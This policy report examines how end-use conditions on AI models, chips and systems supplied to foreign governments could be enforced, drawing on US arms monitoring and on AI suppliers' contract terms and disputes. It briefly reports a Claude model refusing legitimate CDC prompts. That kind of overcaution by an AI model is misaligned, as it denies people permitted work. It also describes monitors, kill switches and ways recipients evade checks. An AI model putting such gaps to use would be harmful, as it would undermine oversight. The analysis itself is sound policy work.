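# End-use conditions on AI capabilities shared with partner governments: what arms, surveillance and spyware controls show about enforcement

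## What end-use conditions are and how AI capabilities reach another government

An end-use condition is a promise by the recipient of a transferred item about what it will use the item for, who may hold it and how it will keep it safe. In September 2026 OpenAI offered the Government of Ukraine its Daybreak programme to help defend civilian infrastructure against cyber attack. The programme gives security teams advanced AI models for finding and fixing software flaws. OpenAI's standard terms for government users of its cyber models forbid offensive operations, resale and use by outside parties, though Ukraine's agreement may vary these terms.

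Governments have attached promises of this sort to weapons for decades. With AI, the supplier may be a government or a company, and the recipient is a partner government, meaning a foreign government that gets the capability by agreement with the supplier. The promise can sit in a treaty-like agreement between two states, in an export licence (a government's permission to send an item abroad) or in a company's contract. It is easy to write down, but it may not be possible to hold a sovereign government to it.

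### Purpose, transfer and security

*U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes three ways a recipient can break its commitments under US arms law. A purpose violation is using an item for something the agreement does not allow, a transfer violation is giving it to someone the supplier has not authorised, and a security violation is failing to protect it. US officials suspected a transfer violation in one country when they noticed markings on US-supplied vehicles suggesting that an unauthorised unit had them. In another country, a stock check showed that night vision devices were missing, which is a security matter.

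The same three headings fit OpenAI's terms quite well. The ban on offensive operations, malware and data theft is a purpose condition. The bans on resale and on sharing login credentials concern transfer. The duty to report suspected unauthorised access immediately is mostly about security. A single loss can fall under more than one heading. Diversion, the movement of an item to a user or place the supplier did not authorise, may result from a deliberate hand-over or from a theft that better security would have prevented.

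Conditions on purpose are especially hard to check. An inspector can notice that a device is missing, but a misused one may be exactly where it should be. Misuse of cyber models is even harder to detect, because searching for a flaw in a power company's software looks much the same whether the team means to patch the flaw or exploit it. The difference may appear only after the answer has left the model. Purpose conditions can also be broad. Where an arms agreement names no purposes, US law applies a statutory list that includes "internal security" and "legitimate self-defense", and a government can justify many uses under either term.

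### Five forms of transfer

How much hold the supplier keeps depends on what it actually hands over.

With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the supplier or its cloud provider runs, and the partner sends requests over a network. The host can at least measure how much the partner uses the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use of its models at up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). Whether the host can also read the requests depends on the contract. Under Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, security teams that want fuller use of Claude models must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, but organisations that already hold an exemption may use the models internally without any data retention.

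A company that hosts a government's cloud and AI services may know little about how they are used but still be able to shut them off, as Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. According to Calcalist, Microsoft's investigators worked from contracts, financial statements and internal correspondence and did not open the unit's data. Part of the evidence was how much storage Israel's defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information it could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. It found support for parts of the story and disabled the cloud storage and AI services in question.

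The host's own government may also be able to cut off access, as when a US export control directive in June 2026 suspended all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The customer on the account may not be the final user. Axios (2026) reported in *Scoop* that British counterparts of the US National Security Agency have said they reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through the UK's AI Security Institute. Such an arrangement could leave a supplier with much poorer records of the agency than of the intermediary. A supplier that wants more control can keep the model to itself and deliver only results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues for this approach because a user who receives a patch or a security alert, and never steers the model directly, poses a much lower risk.

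A customer-controlled deployment runs on the recipient's own or isolated computers. The best-documented example has a domestic customer, the US military, which has used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls those terms "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with the model. A built-in monitor scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The company told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios's *Anthropic* (2026). It had an interest in saying so, since the government was accusing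 it of keeping a back door, but the government later backed away from that accusation and the district court treated the lack of access as undisputed.

In such a deployment, the supplier can still withhold new versions and support. It can also train the model before delivery to refuse certain requests, which needs no connection afterwards. This method is blunt and can block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

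A supplier gives up more control when it hands over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer, so after delivery the supplier cannot see how it is used or switch it off. The delivery itself can also go unnoticed. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that AI models almost always cross borders as intangible transfers, so authorities need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. The law is also unsettled. Export control lists may cover a trained model as "software" or "technology" if it is closely enough tied to a controlled item, but many general-purpose models have no such tie, and anything in the public domain is generally exempt.

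AI chips, the processors on which models train and run, are physical objects, so a supplier can record their serial numbers and ask to see them in the data centre where they should be. Inspecting the chips doesn't show what they are computing, so limits on where they are or who owns them are far easier to check than limits on what they are used for. Unless the maker has built in a remote lock, installed chips keep working whatever the seller later decides, and the seller's influence comes from controlling future shipments and software support.

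Finished systems combine a model with data and a task, such as picking targets or searching intercepted calls. The narrower task makes rules easier to write. Brockmann observes that arms producers often assemble their own training data for such products, which makes it easier to show that the software falls under export controls. How much the seller can monitor or stop depends on the product's design. A surveillance product that runs partly on the vendor's servers, or that must fetch regular updates, gives the vendor some records and some ability to shut it down, but the same product on a sealed military network may provide neither.

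### The enforcement chain

Enforcement has four steps: writing the condition, detecting a possible breach, deciding whether it was one, and imposing a penalty. In US arms transfers, defence officials at embassies do much of the detecting, through post-delivery checks called end-use monitoring, and the State Department investigates. The President or Congress may then determine that a substantial violation occurred, which makes the recipient ineligible for further transfers until the President is satisfied that the violation has stopped and will not recur.

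A company that hosts a model can take all four steps itself. OpenAI's terms require the customer to report misuse, let the company act "in its sole discretion", and allow it to suspend or terminate access without a refund. This is quicker than the arms procedure, but it leaves the judgment to a firm that also wants to keep the customer. Loss of the service is the main penalty the company can threaten. The terms also make customers cover certain legal costs of misuse, except for government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to that. *Ukraine is already on the front line* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that Ukraine's access is free, so denying a refund would not penalise it.

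A condition can also fail at the first step, when a customer refuses it. The US military demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. When the company would not drop its last two restrictions, the government designated it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August 2026 that this was unlawful retaliation. A foreign partner has no such powers over an American company, but it can turn to vendors that have never raised the issue, as the Secretary of War said he could.

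Once a condition exists, a simple model describes its force:

**Expected cost of a breach = P(detected) × P(found a violation, given detection) × P(punished, given a finding) × size of the punishment**

A recipient that weighs only gains and losses will keep the condition when the expected penalty for a breach exceeds what it would gain from one. As Parkinson describes it in *Endogenous Deterrence Costs*, the standard theory of law enforcement uses three inputs: how likely a breach is to be detected, how often detected breaches are prosecuted, and how heavy the punishment is. For dealings between governments, it makes sense to split prosecution into a finding and a sanction, because officials may conclude that a partner broke its word and then do nothing about it. A vaguely written condition makes a finding less likely, because an investigator cannot say with confidence that anyone broke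 it.

In an invented example, losing access would cost a partner $100 million, a breach would gain it $10 million, and each of the three probabilities is 0.8. The expected cost of a breach is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $51.2 million, so the breach isn't worthwhile. If investigations rarely reach a conclusion and the second probability falls to 0.05, the expected cost drops to $3.2 million and the breach pays, even though detection and punishment are as good as before. Perfect detection would raise the expected cost only to $4 million, and doubling the penalty would raise it only to $6.4 million. Raising the chance of a finding to 0.4, half its original value, would bring it to $25.6 million.

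A given percentage improvement in any factor raises the product by the same percentage, but a link at 0.8 can improve by at most a quarter, while a link at 0.05 can increase up to twentyfold. An old answer in law and economics is to leave the weak link alone and raise the penalty in inverse proportion to the probability of punishment. In the example that overall probability is 0.032, so the penalty would have to exceed $312.5 million to outweigh a gain of $10 million. Few suppliers can threaten a penalty that large, and fewer would impose it on an ally.

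That reluctance exposes a flaw in the model, which treats its factors as independent. Parkinson objects to the standard theory because these factors often affect one another. US law is a plausible example. With some exceptions, it requires future arms transfers to end once a recipient is found in substantial violation, which gives officials who value the relationship a reason not to make the finding. A harsher penalty could then lower the second probability and leave the partner with less to fear. The model also omits timing. *Deterrence*, a chapter on criminal justice reform, lists immediacy with certainty and severity as the classic elements of punishment, and argues for putting effort into the certainty of apprehension. Its evidence concerns crime, but a sanction that arrives after the war is over presumably does little to deter a defence ministry either.

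### Weapons and spyware as precedents

The few AI cases date from 2025 and 2026. Arms transfers have a far longer record. The United States has supplied more than 100 foreign partners, and its transfers reached $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to State Department figures cited by GAO. Surveillance equipment and spyware (commercial software that defeats a device's protections to extract data or take control) have a shorter history but resemble AI more closely. Private firms sell them to police and intelligence agencies, which use them in secret and can track a journalist with the same product they use to track a kidnapper.

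One way AI differs from these precedents is that software can be copied. US inspection programmes check inventories by serial number, which works because a partner that gives away a missile no longer has it. The same check would not detect that a partner had given away a copy of a model, because the partner would still have the original to show the inspector.

A company that hosts software can close a customer's account remotely the same day, whereas a seller of helicopters can withhold spare parts and wait for the fleet to deteriorate. Revocation, which means ending the use of something already supplied, is therefore a practical sanction for hosted AI but seldom for weapons. However, it does not remove what the customer has already taken out. Lawfare recounts that unnamed Israeli military officials told local media that Unit 8200 had backed up its data before Microsoft acted. The officials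 had good reason to play down the damage, but backing up data is easy, and a government that has used a hosted model to find flaws in an adversary's network will still know about them after the account is closed.

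## How the conditions are written and what the recipient promises

A foreign government that buys weapons from the US government signs a letter of offer and acceptance, the contract for that sale. Most of the end-use conditions in the letter come from statute. Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, codified as *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, requires the buyer to make promises about use, transfer and security before any sale. The buyer must allow only its own officers, employees and agents to have the item, and must protect it about as well as the United States would. It needs the President's consent before using the item for another purpose or transferring it to anyone else.

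### What an arms buyer signs

The letter's standard terms, published in the manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon agency that oversees these sales, set out the permitted purposes. These include internal security, legitimate self-defence, stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, collective action under the UN Charter, and public works by the armed forces of less developed countries. Internal security alone could cover fighting an insurgency or breaking up a demonstration. The parties can set narrower purposes by writing them into the agreement, and the act treats a substantial breach of those as seriously as a breach of the general list.

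The buyer "agrees" to the list of purposes but only "notes" its obligations under international humanitarian and human rights law. Those obligations bind the buyer anyway, but it would be easier to show that an unlawful air strike broke the letter itself if the buyer had agreed to them there. Another clause, which is much more specific, bars the buyer from transferring the items to Cyprus or using them to further the island's division. Investigators can establish whether a rifle is in Cyprus more easily than whether its use furthered the division.

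The President may consent to a recipient passing an item on only if the United States would itself transfer the item to the proposed new holder. For major equipment that originally cost $14 million or more, the President must normally also notify Congress and wait 30 days, or 15 if the new holder is a NATO member or one of five other allies (some transfers among these countries have higher thresholds). Minor American components inside another country's weapons may go to the same group of allies with notice after the fact. DSCA's terms also forbid the buyer to modify or replicate the items, or to retransfer "replicas" or "derivatives", without consent. A supplier of model weights would want similar language, and would need to say whether a derivative includes a retrained copy of the model or a smaller model trained on its answers.

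Since the end of November 1999, any agreement to sell an item on the US munitions list has also had to preserve the United States' right to verify credible reports of unauthorised use. DSCA's version is slightly broader because it omits the word "credible". A separate term requires the buyer to allow scheduled inspections and physical inventories on request, and to open its own inventory records, unless the two sides have agreed on another method.

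When the Pentagon gives away equipment to build up a partner's forces, the transfer doesn't include the standard terms, according to *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024) from DSCU, the Pentagon's university for officials who run such programmes. The partner instead makes its promises in a separate agreement under Section 505 of the Foreign Assistance Act. These promises have to be general because the agreement covers items that arrive under various US programmes, whereas a letter of offer deals with specific items. For some equipment, US officials therefore ask the partner to sign something more detailed. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring* mentions control plans for night vision devices and letters of intent for certain drones. This arrangement would suit AI quite well, because a standing promise could cover the whole relationship while each new system came with its own short list of rules.

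### Who can enforce a promise by a state

The arms letter is an agreement between two governments. DSCA's terms place it under US law, but both sides agree to settle disagreements by consultation and not to take them to "any international tribunal or third party". Before delivery, the United States can cancel or suspend a sale in "unusual and compelling circumstances". Ownership normally passes to the buyer when the goods are first shipped, so after that the United States relies on the buyer's promise and can't reclaim the goods as its own property. DSCU notes that the United States keeps title to goods it leases or lends.

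After delivery, the supplier's main threat is to withhold future supplies. Under Section 3, a substantial violation of any of the three kinds makes a country ineligible for American credit and loan guarantees for arms. Only a purpose violation also stops cash sales and deliveries. The President can keep those going by certifying that a halt would seriously harm US security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution against the country. The Foreign Assistance Act has a separate cut-off. Section 3's harshest penalty therefore applies only to purpose violations, which inspectors are least likely to prove.

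An export licence, by contrast, mainly binds the exporter. The licensing government can withdraw the licence or prosecute a company within its territory, but its main recourse against the foreign ministry that receives the item is to refuse the next licence. For AI, there may be no licence to attach conditions to. Under the international standards that SIPRI describes, software that is not on a control list is controlled only in special cases, such as use in a weapons of mass destruction programme or military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. A general-purpose model going to a friendly government could easily fall outside both, though individual states may have stricter rules. Without a licence, conditions could still come from the company's contract.

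If a government breaks its promises, the company can stop performing the contract, which is a serious threat when the company hosts the service. Suing is less promising because foreign states are generally immune in another country's courts, though there is a common exception for commercial dealings. The company would also have to put a figure on its own loss, which is difficult when the people harmed by a ministry's surveillance are not parties to the contract. If it won, it would still have to collect.

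Sometimes the government using the system has not signed the contract. The US military got Claude through other companies' platforms, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it was those companies that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Similarly, if a supplier sells to a foreign ministry through a reseller and the ministry makes no promise itself, the supplier may have a claim only against the reseller, which may have done nothing wrong and cannot control the ministry.

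### How wording decides a case

In one of the 12 incidents GAO examined in its 2025 audit, DSCA had reported that a partner might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department concluded there was no violation, because the letter of offer had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. The department cabled the embassy to get the requirements clarified.

Officials could reach that conclusion without approving of what the partner had done, because they had no clear limit to judge it against. The letter may have included the standard list of purposes, as it normally does, but the list evidently didn't settle the question. GAO doesn't identify the partner or describe the flights, so we can't tell how serious the conduct was. We also can't tell how often poor wording ends a case, because the State Department could document its findings or actions for only two of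 the 12 incidents.

GAO also describes a case with a clearer rule. A partner moved American fighter jets and operated them from bases the US government had not approved, and the State Department confirmed a security violation. Investigators could check the jets' location with satellite images or a visit, whereas the aircraft case discussed above depended on purpose. A supplier that cares about purpose can often write a condition about place, unit or record-keeping as an imperfect substitute that can allow investigators to reach a finding.

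### What counts as misuse of AI

A drafter who wants to forbid the misuse of a chemical can borrow a definition from a treaty, but there is no such definition for AI. Export controls already give clear guidance on AI for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as SIPRI observes, and the Arms Trade Treaty and the Geneva Conventions set general standards for conventional arms. But after many years of discussion, states still disagree about which military and security uses of AI are too dangerous to supply, including how much autonomy a weapon may have and whether AI may select targets or advise commanders. SIPRI suggests that governments say publicly which uses should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons, and that control lists describe sensitive technologies such as facial recognition by technical parameters. Until governments do this, each supplier has to write its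 own definitions.

Developers usually start with a usage policy for all customers and then negotiate exceptions for governments. By January 2026, the version of Anthropic's policy for the US military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. OpenAI's cyber terms ban offensive operations, so an intrusion into an enemy network could breach OpenAI's terms but be allowed under Anthropic's. A partner government with access to both would send the work to the more permissive supplier.

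Anthropic's two remaining restrictions, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", identify real dangers, but both phrases need a definition before anyone can find a breach. An investigator would need to know how many people make surveillance "mass", and whether analysing data bought from a broker counts. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous if a human approves each target but spends only five seconds doing so.

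Conditions are even harder to enforce on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A licence can forbid specific military or surveillance uses. Because export controls exempt material in the public domain, that licence may be the only condition that applies. The developer may not know which governments have copies, has no right to inspect them and has no further deliveries to withhold. The licence may influence a ministry's lawyers or a contractor worried about a lawsuit, but a secret service that downloads the model without telling anyone has little reason to obey it.

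### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The best-documented dispute over the wording of AI conditions is between a supplier and its own government. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms already banned mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the district court found that the Department had not regarded the bans as a security risk. That autumn, in talks about a new deployment, the Department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic responded by giving up most of its other restrictions.

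Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. The company was also concerned that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them. Amodei offered to help the Department move to another vendor if it preferred.

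The Department's position was that a contractor should not restrict the military beyond what the law requires. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. But Michael's complaint points to a drafting problem. Arms law also requires the holder to get consent before departing from the terms, but a request made during an air raid can't wait a month, as a request to pass on old artillery can. If a supplier offers exceptions, the contract should state in advance who can grant them and what the user may do if the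 supplier doesn't respond.

Michael also faulted Anthropic because one of its executives, speaking to a software vendor, had apparently questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. The record does not show what concerned the executive, and Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. An arms buyer agrees beforehand that the supplier may look into reports of misuse, so it is harder for the buyer to treat a question as a hostile act.

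The ruling for Anthropic in August 2026 did not end the dispute, because the Department had also excluded the company under a different statute. On 25 September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that the court probably would. Both cases concern what the government may do to a supplier that insists on conditions, and neither is an attempt to enforce those conditions against the military.

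The case offers little evidence of how a dispute with a partner government would end, because much of it has no foreign equivalent. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and a foreign defence minister cannot invoke that law. Anthropic could invoke the US Constitution against its own government, but it would ordinarily have no such claim against a foreign ministry that dropped it for insisting on its terms.

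"All lawful uses" is a weaker condition abroad than in the United States. The US military must at least obey statutes that Congress wrote and answer to courts that it does not run. When a foreign government agrees to the same condition, the law that applies will usually be its own, and a government that controls its parliament can legalise whatever it wants to do. The supplier could specify international humanitarian law instead, but it would then face the lack of agreement that SIPRI describes. The supplier also can't simply reuse the terms it wrote for the US government, because a ban on the mass surveillance of Americans does not protect the partner country's citizens.

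### One system under two clauses

Suppose, in an invented case, that a supplier provides a partner's interior ministry with an AI system that transcribes and searches recorded phone calls. The system runs on the ministry's own servers, so the supplier sees only what the contract entitles it to see. A vague condition might read:

> The recipient will use the system only for legitimate security purposes and in accordance with applicable law.

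A testable condition for the same system is longer:

> The recipient will search only calls recorded under a court warrant, and will enter the warrant number before each search. Only staff of the units in Annex A may have accounts. The recipient will keep a complete log of searches for three years and give it, with the matching warrants, to the supplier's inspectors within ten working days of a request. Any search without a valid warrant number, account outside Annex A, missing log entry or refused request is a breach.

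Four incidents would come out as follows.

| Incident | Vague clause | Testable clause |
|---|---|---|
| Officers search a journalist's calls without a warrant | The ministry replies that the journalist was a security threat, and that its law allows the search | Breach, because the log shows no valid warrant number |
| The ministry gives accounts to military intelligence | Probably no breach, since the purpose is still security | Breach, because the unit is not in Annex A |
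| Somebody deletes a month of logs | No breach, since nobody promised to keep them | Breach, whatever the logs contained |
| A compliant judge signs a warrant for the journalist's calls | Arguably a breach | No breach |

In the first three incidents, the longer clause lets an inspector reach a finding from records, without proving what the ministry intended. It also makes detection more likely, because the ministry has to keep evidence it might otherwise never have created. The ministry could still copy the recordings and search them with another tool, and neither step would appear in the log. It may also refuse to let foreigners read its warrants. It might accept an auditor whom both sides trust, but that auditor would be somewhat less independent.

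In the fourth incident, the ministry has met every test and is still spying on a journalist. The vague clause at least gives the supplier grounds to object, so it makes sense to keep both the clause and the tests, and to state that passing the tests does not excuse a use that violates the clause. The supplier would probably not win that argument with the ministry, but it would not need to if it had reserved the right to withhold updates and refuse renewal on reasonable suspicion.

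## Inspecting transferred weapons

The US government has two programmes for checking whether foreign partners keep their promises about American weapons. Golden Sentry, which DSCA manages, covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. Blue Lantern, a State Department programme, covers weapons that American companies sell abroad under an export licence. Both carry out a 1996 amendment to the Arms Export Control Act, which requires "reasonable assurance", so far as is practicable, that recipients are respecting the limits on use, transfer and security.

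### Golden Sentry

Most items receive only routine monitoring. Every quarter, an official at the US embassy must observe at least one American-supplied item or group of items and record the check in a database. Officials usually do this while on other business. The standard is low. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of monitoring in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, describes one check that consisted of seeing a social media post of an American-supplied aeroplane being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines. For another, officials watched five helicopters fly during an Independence Day celebration. Even so, the embassy offices in Guatemala and Honduras each recorded checks in all four quarters in only one of the five years that GAO examined.

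Enhanced monitoring is much stricter and applies to sensitive items such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles and some night vision devices. Before delivery, the US military service supplying the item normally has to certify that the partner's storage site is secure, and it sends the serial numbers to DSCA for the database. Embassy officials should then make a first inventory within 90 days. After that, they check every item by serial number and inspect the site's security once a year. One official told GAO that he always looked at the container seals when counting missiles, and examined a missile for tampering if its seal was broken. The partner must report any missile it fires and any sensitive item it loses or destroys.

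DSCA also sends its own teams to inspect selected countries. It announces the year's visits in advance, and about 90 days before each one it tells the embassy which items the team wants to see. This notice does little to weaken a check that weapons are still there, because a partner that has given a missile away will struggle to get it back in three months. But a partner that has misused a vehicle can hide this by returning it to its proper place before the team arrives. When intelligence or other reports suggest a violation, DSCA can order an unscheduled inspection of particular items, though the inspectors may still have to wait for clearance to travel.

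An inventory can miss weapons if officials are wrong about which ones they have to check. In El Salvador, GAO found 303 items on a list for enhanced monitoring, but officials had checked only 35 because they mistakenly thought the other 268 were exempt. In Honduras, officials made the same mistake about 70 night vision devices, but a Pentagon spreadsheet showed the checks as complete. According to GAO, by June 2026 the Pentagon had told its regional military commands to review the data at least every quarter.

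### Blue Lantern

Blue Lantern staff make some checks before State grants a licence and others afterwards. Only a check before licensing can stop a bad sale. State checks selected cases, which it chooses by looking for 20 warning signs, such as an unfamiliar buyer or a request for something that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It has no annual minimum number of checks. This is a sensible way to catch front companies and smugglers, but it is less suited to partner governments, which are familiar buyers and may want a weapon for an ordinary reason and later misuse it.

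With two programmes, it is also possible that neither will investigate a report of misuse. Neither State nor the Pentagon investigated a 2018 Miami Herald report that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. When GAO asked about it, State officials said it was unclear whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a Pentagon programme, and suggested asking the Blue Lantern staff. Those staff replied that State had not determined that the rifles came from a commercial sale. The Pentagon had given Honduras similar rifles, but it did not answer GAO's questions about whether it had reviewed the allegations.

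### What the checks can detect

Golden Sentry checks establish whether a partner still has an item and stores it securely. The Pentagon's guidance describes the program as a way to verify that partners use items as agreed, but officials told GAO in 2022 that the checks were not designed to do this. A vehicle in secure storage would pass regardless of where the partner had recently used it.

In a letter responding to GAO, the Pentagon accepted that its staff were unlikely to observe misuse, because their visits do not include watching the partner's operations. It said third parties were more likely to provide such information. Relying on third parties would be reasonable if officials followed up their reports, but the Honduran case suggests that they often don't. State Department officials also told GAO that they had not considered using the department's own human rights reports as leads.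 The 2021 report on El Salvador, for example, described credible accounts of security forces unlawfully killing suspected gang members.

In February 2025, DSCA was tracking more than 150 possible violations, according to GAO. Embassy officials had detected many of them, partners had reported 15 themselves, and 12 had come to light through news or social media. Twelve is a small number for more than 100 partners. Misuse may be rare, or officials may seldom record what they read in the press. GAO found that in Guatemala the Pentagon and State had initially recorded only one of the five allegations they had reviewed.

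GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how partners use equipment, and the Pentagon agreed. Three years later, in December 2025, Pentagon officials said they were still working with the State Department to implement a study. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

### The Guatemalan Jeeps

Between 2013 and 2018 the United States gave Guatemala 220 Jeeps for task forces of police, soldiers and customs officials fighting drug trafficking, mainly along the border. On 31 August 2018 President Jimmy Morales announced he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed commission against impunity, which was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. The same day, seven of the Jeeps, with weapons mounted, circled the US embassy and later parked in front of the commission's headquarters. The US government regarded this as intimidation. A Guatemalan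 official denied it and said the Jeeps had orders to "protect different justice and security entities".

Four more allegations followed. In October 2018 the press published a photograph of a Jeep patrolling a university campus whose students had protested against Morales, and in January 2019 there were two reports of Jeeps patrolling Guatemala City. In October 2021 news outlets and social media accounts reported Jeeps at a protest against a mining company. The Pentagon tried to authenticate the pictures from that protest but could not establish where or when they were taken.

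None of these allegations came from an inspection. The Jeeps were outside Golden Sentry because the law under which the United States supplied them did not require that kind of monitoring. This also left it unclear who should investigate. However, officials told GAO that they would have responded the same way if the Jeeps had been in the programme, and an inventory would probably have found nothing wrong. Officials checked on Jeeps in Guatemala during fiscal year 2021, including at the unit accused of the earlier misuse. The allegation about the mining protest concerned the same unit and came less than four weeks after that fiscal year ended.

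The Pentagon concluded that Guatemala had repeatedly misused the vehicles. In February 2019 it stopped all further equipment and training for the task forces, and it held back 38 more Jeeps that had already reached Guatemala and were worth almost $3 million. But it had no authority to retrieve the misused vehicles. In May 2022 it asked Guatemala to move them to the military, and Guatemala agreed but had not done so by July.

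The misuse in the first incident was obvious because the offenders drove up to the US embassy. A member of Congress later asked how the government would notice less obvious misuse, and the Pentagon and the State Department pointed to Golden Sentry.

### Counting weapons in Ukraine

In Ukraine, US officials had trouble reaching the weapons they were supposed to inspect. The US embassy in Kyiv suspended most of its work from February to May 2022. The Defense Department Inspector General's report *The DoD's Accountability of Equipment Provided to Ukraine* (2022) found that officials could not monitor equipment that year as policy required, because both routine and enhanced checks depend on access in person. Instead, they asked Ukraine for receipts and updates, and used automated tracking and intelligence reports. Intelligence could help with large items such as helicopters but was of little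 use for smaller items such as night vision devices.

In late 2022 the United States and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine's armed forces would do their own inventories, and the US Defense Security Cooperation Agency changed its rules to allow this in hostile environments. US officials or their contractors should still count every sensitive item before it enters such an environment. The partner then sends records giving each item's serial number, the date someone saw it, and whether the partner still has it in service or has used, lost or destroyed it.

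The backlog was large at first. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that on 2 June 2023 inventories were overdue for sensitive items worth $1.005 billion, or 59% of the $1.699 billion total. An overdue item is one that nobody has counted in time, which doesn't mean that it is missing. Reuters noted that the review had not tried to determine whether anyone had diverted the weapons. By the end of May 2024, according to DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), the overdue items were worth $200 million out of $2.61 billion, or about 8% by value. (DoD OIG gives a figure of 12%, which appears to be a share of the number of items.)

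Only part of this improvement came from finding and counting more weapons. US officials also took items off the overdue list when Ukraine reported that it had used, lost or destroyed them. Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and 91% of those had never been inventoried. US officials said that Ukraine had not recorded the serial numbers of the Javelin and Stinger missiles it fired in 2022 and 2023. DoD OIG judged that Ukraine had probably used many of the uncounted missiles in combat, which is very plausible for an army under invasion but now almost impossible to check.

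The self-reports also contained mistakes. Ukraine listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended and later reported that it still had them. These look like honest errors, since Ukraine's own later inventory revealed them. But a partner could use the same kind of entry to hide a sale, by reporting that it had fired a missile it had sold.

Monitoring also had gaps for arms donated by other countries. GAO reported that State had authorised 217 transfers of American-made arms to Ukraine from third countries by April 2024. DoD OIG found that 30% of the sensitive items that arrived this way had no inventory data in the American database, partly because nobody was clearly responsible for telling the embassy offices about every approved transfer.

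The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve reported in *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026) that the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of the weapons it had supplied, though the Pentagon does not count battlefield capture as illicit diversion. The finding is reassuring, particularly after four years of war and close attention from Congress and the press, but it rests partly on a self-reporting system that the Pentagon has never formally evaluated. GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) recommended such an evaluation, and in March 2026 officials said they would take steps to carry one out.

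Inspectors also lose access for reasons other than war. Officials at several embassies told GAO that they could not reach stores of sensitive weapons because of security concerns or because the partner had restricted their access. Under DSCA's rules, a visit results in an unfavourable report if the partner does not give the DSCA team the credentials it needs to enter a site.

### The case for the system

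The Pentagon argued in its 2022 letter that inspection is only one of its assurances, and that a partner that wants more American weapons has a strong interest in keeping its word. It said that when a concern arises, the partner has usually misunderstood the need for permission rather than acted in bad faith. That explanation probably fits many storage and transfer problems, but it does not fit Guatemala, where the allegations continued after US officials had complained.

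Golden Sentry seems to exist mainly to protect technology, and it checks the right things for that purpose. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) sets out three dangers that can justify enhanced monitoring. An adversary might learn about a critical American technology, someone might compromise the encryption in a device, or a weapon that is easy to carry and hide might reach people planning an attack. Serial numbers and secure stores are sensible protections against these dangers, which all involve a weapon or its secrets getting out. The criteria do not cover misuse by the rightful holder, so a Jeep would meet none of them even if its owner used it to commit abuses.

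Inspectors also cannot follow a partner's troops into battle to see what they fire at, and US officials in Ukraine often could not reach the depots. Enhanced checks take staff time from both governments, which is one reason DSCA now requires a general, an admiral or a senior civilian to sign any military department's recommendation to add an item to those checks.

However, the law requires assurance about use as well as security. It requires this only as far as is practicable, but that limit excuses little in a country at peace. Officials could follow up press reports and State's own human rights findings without going near a front line. They could also ask a partner to keep vehicle logbooks, which inspectors could compare with the photographs.

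### Chips and software

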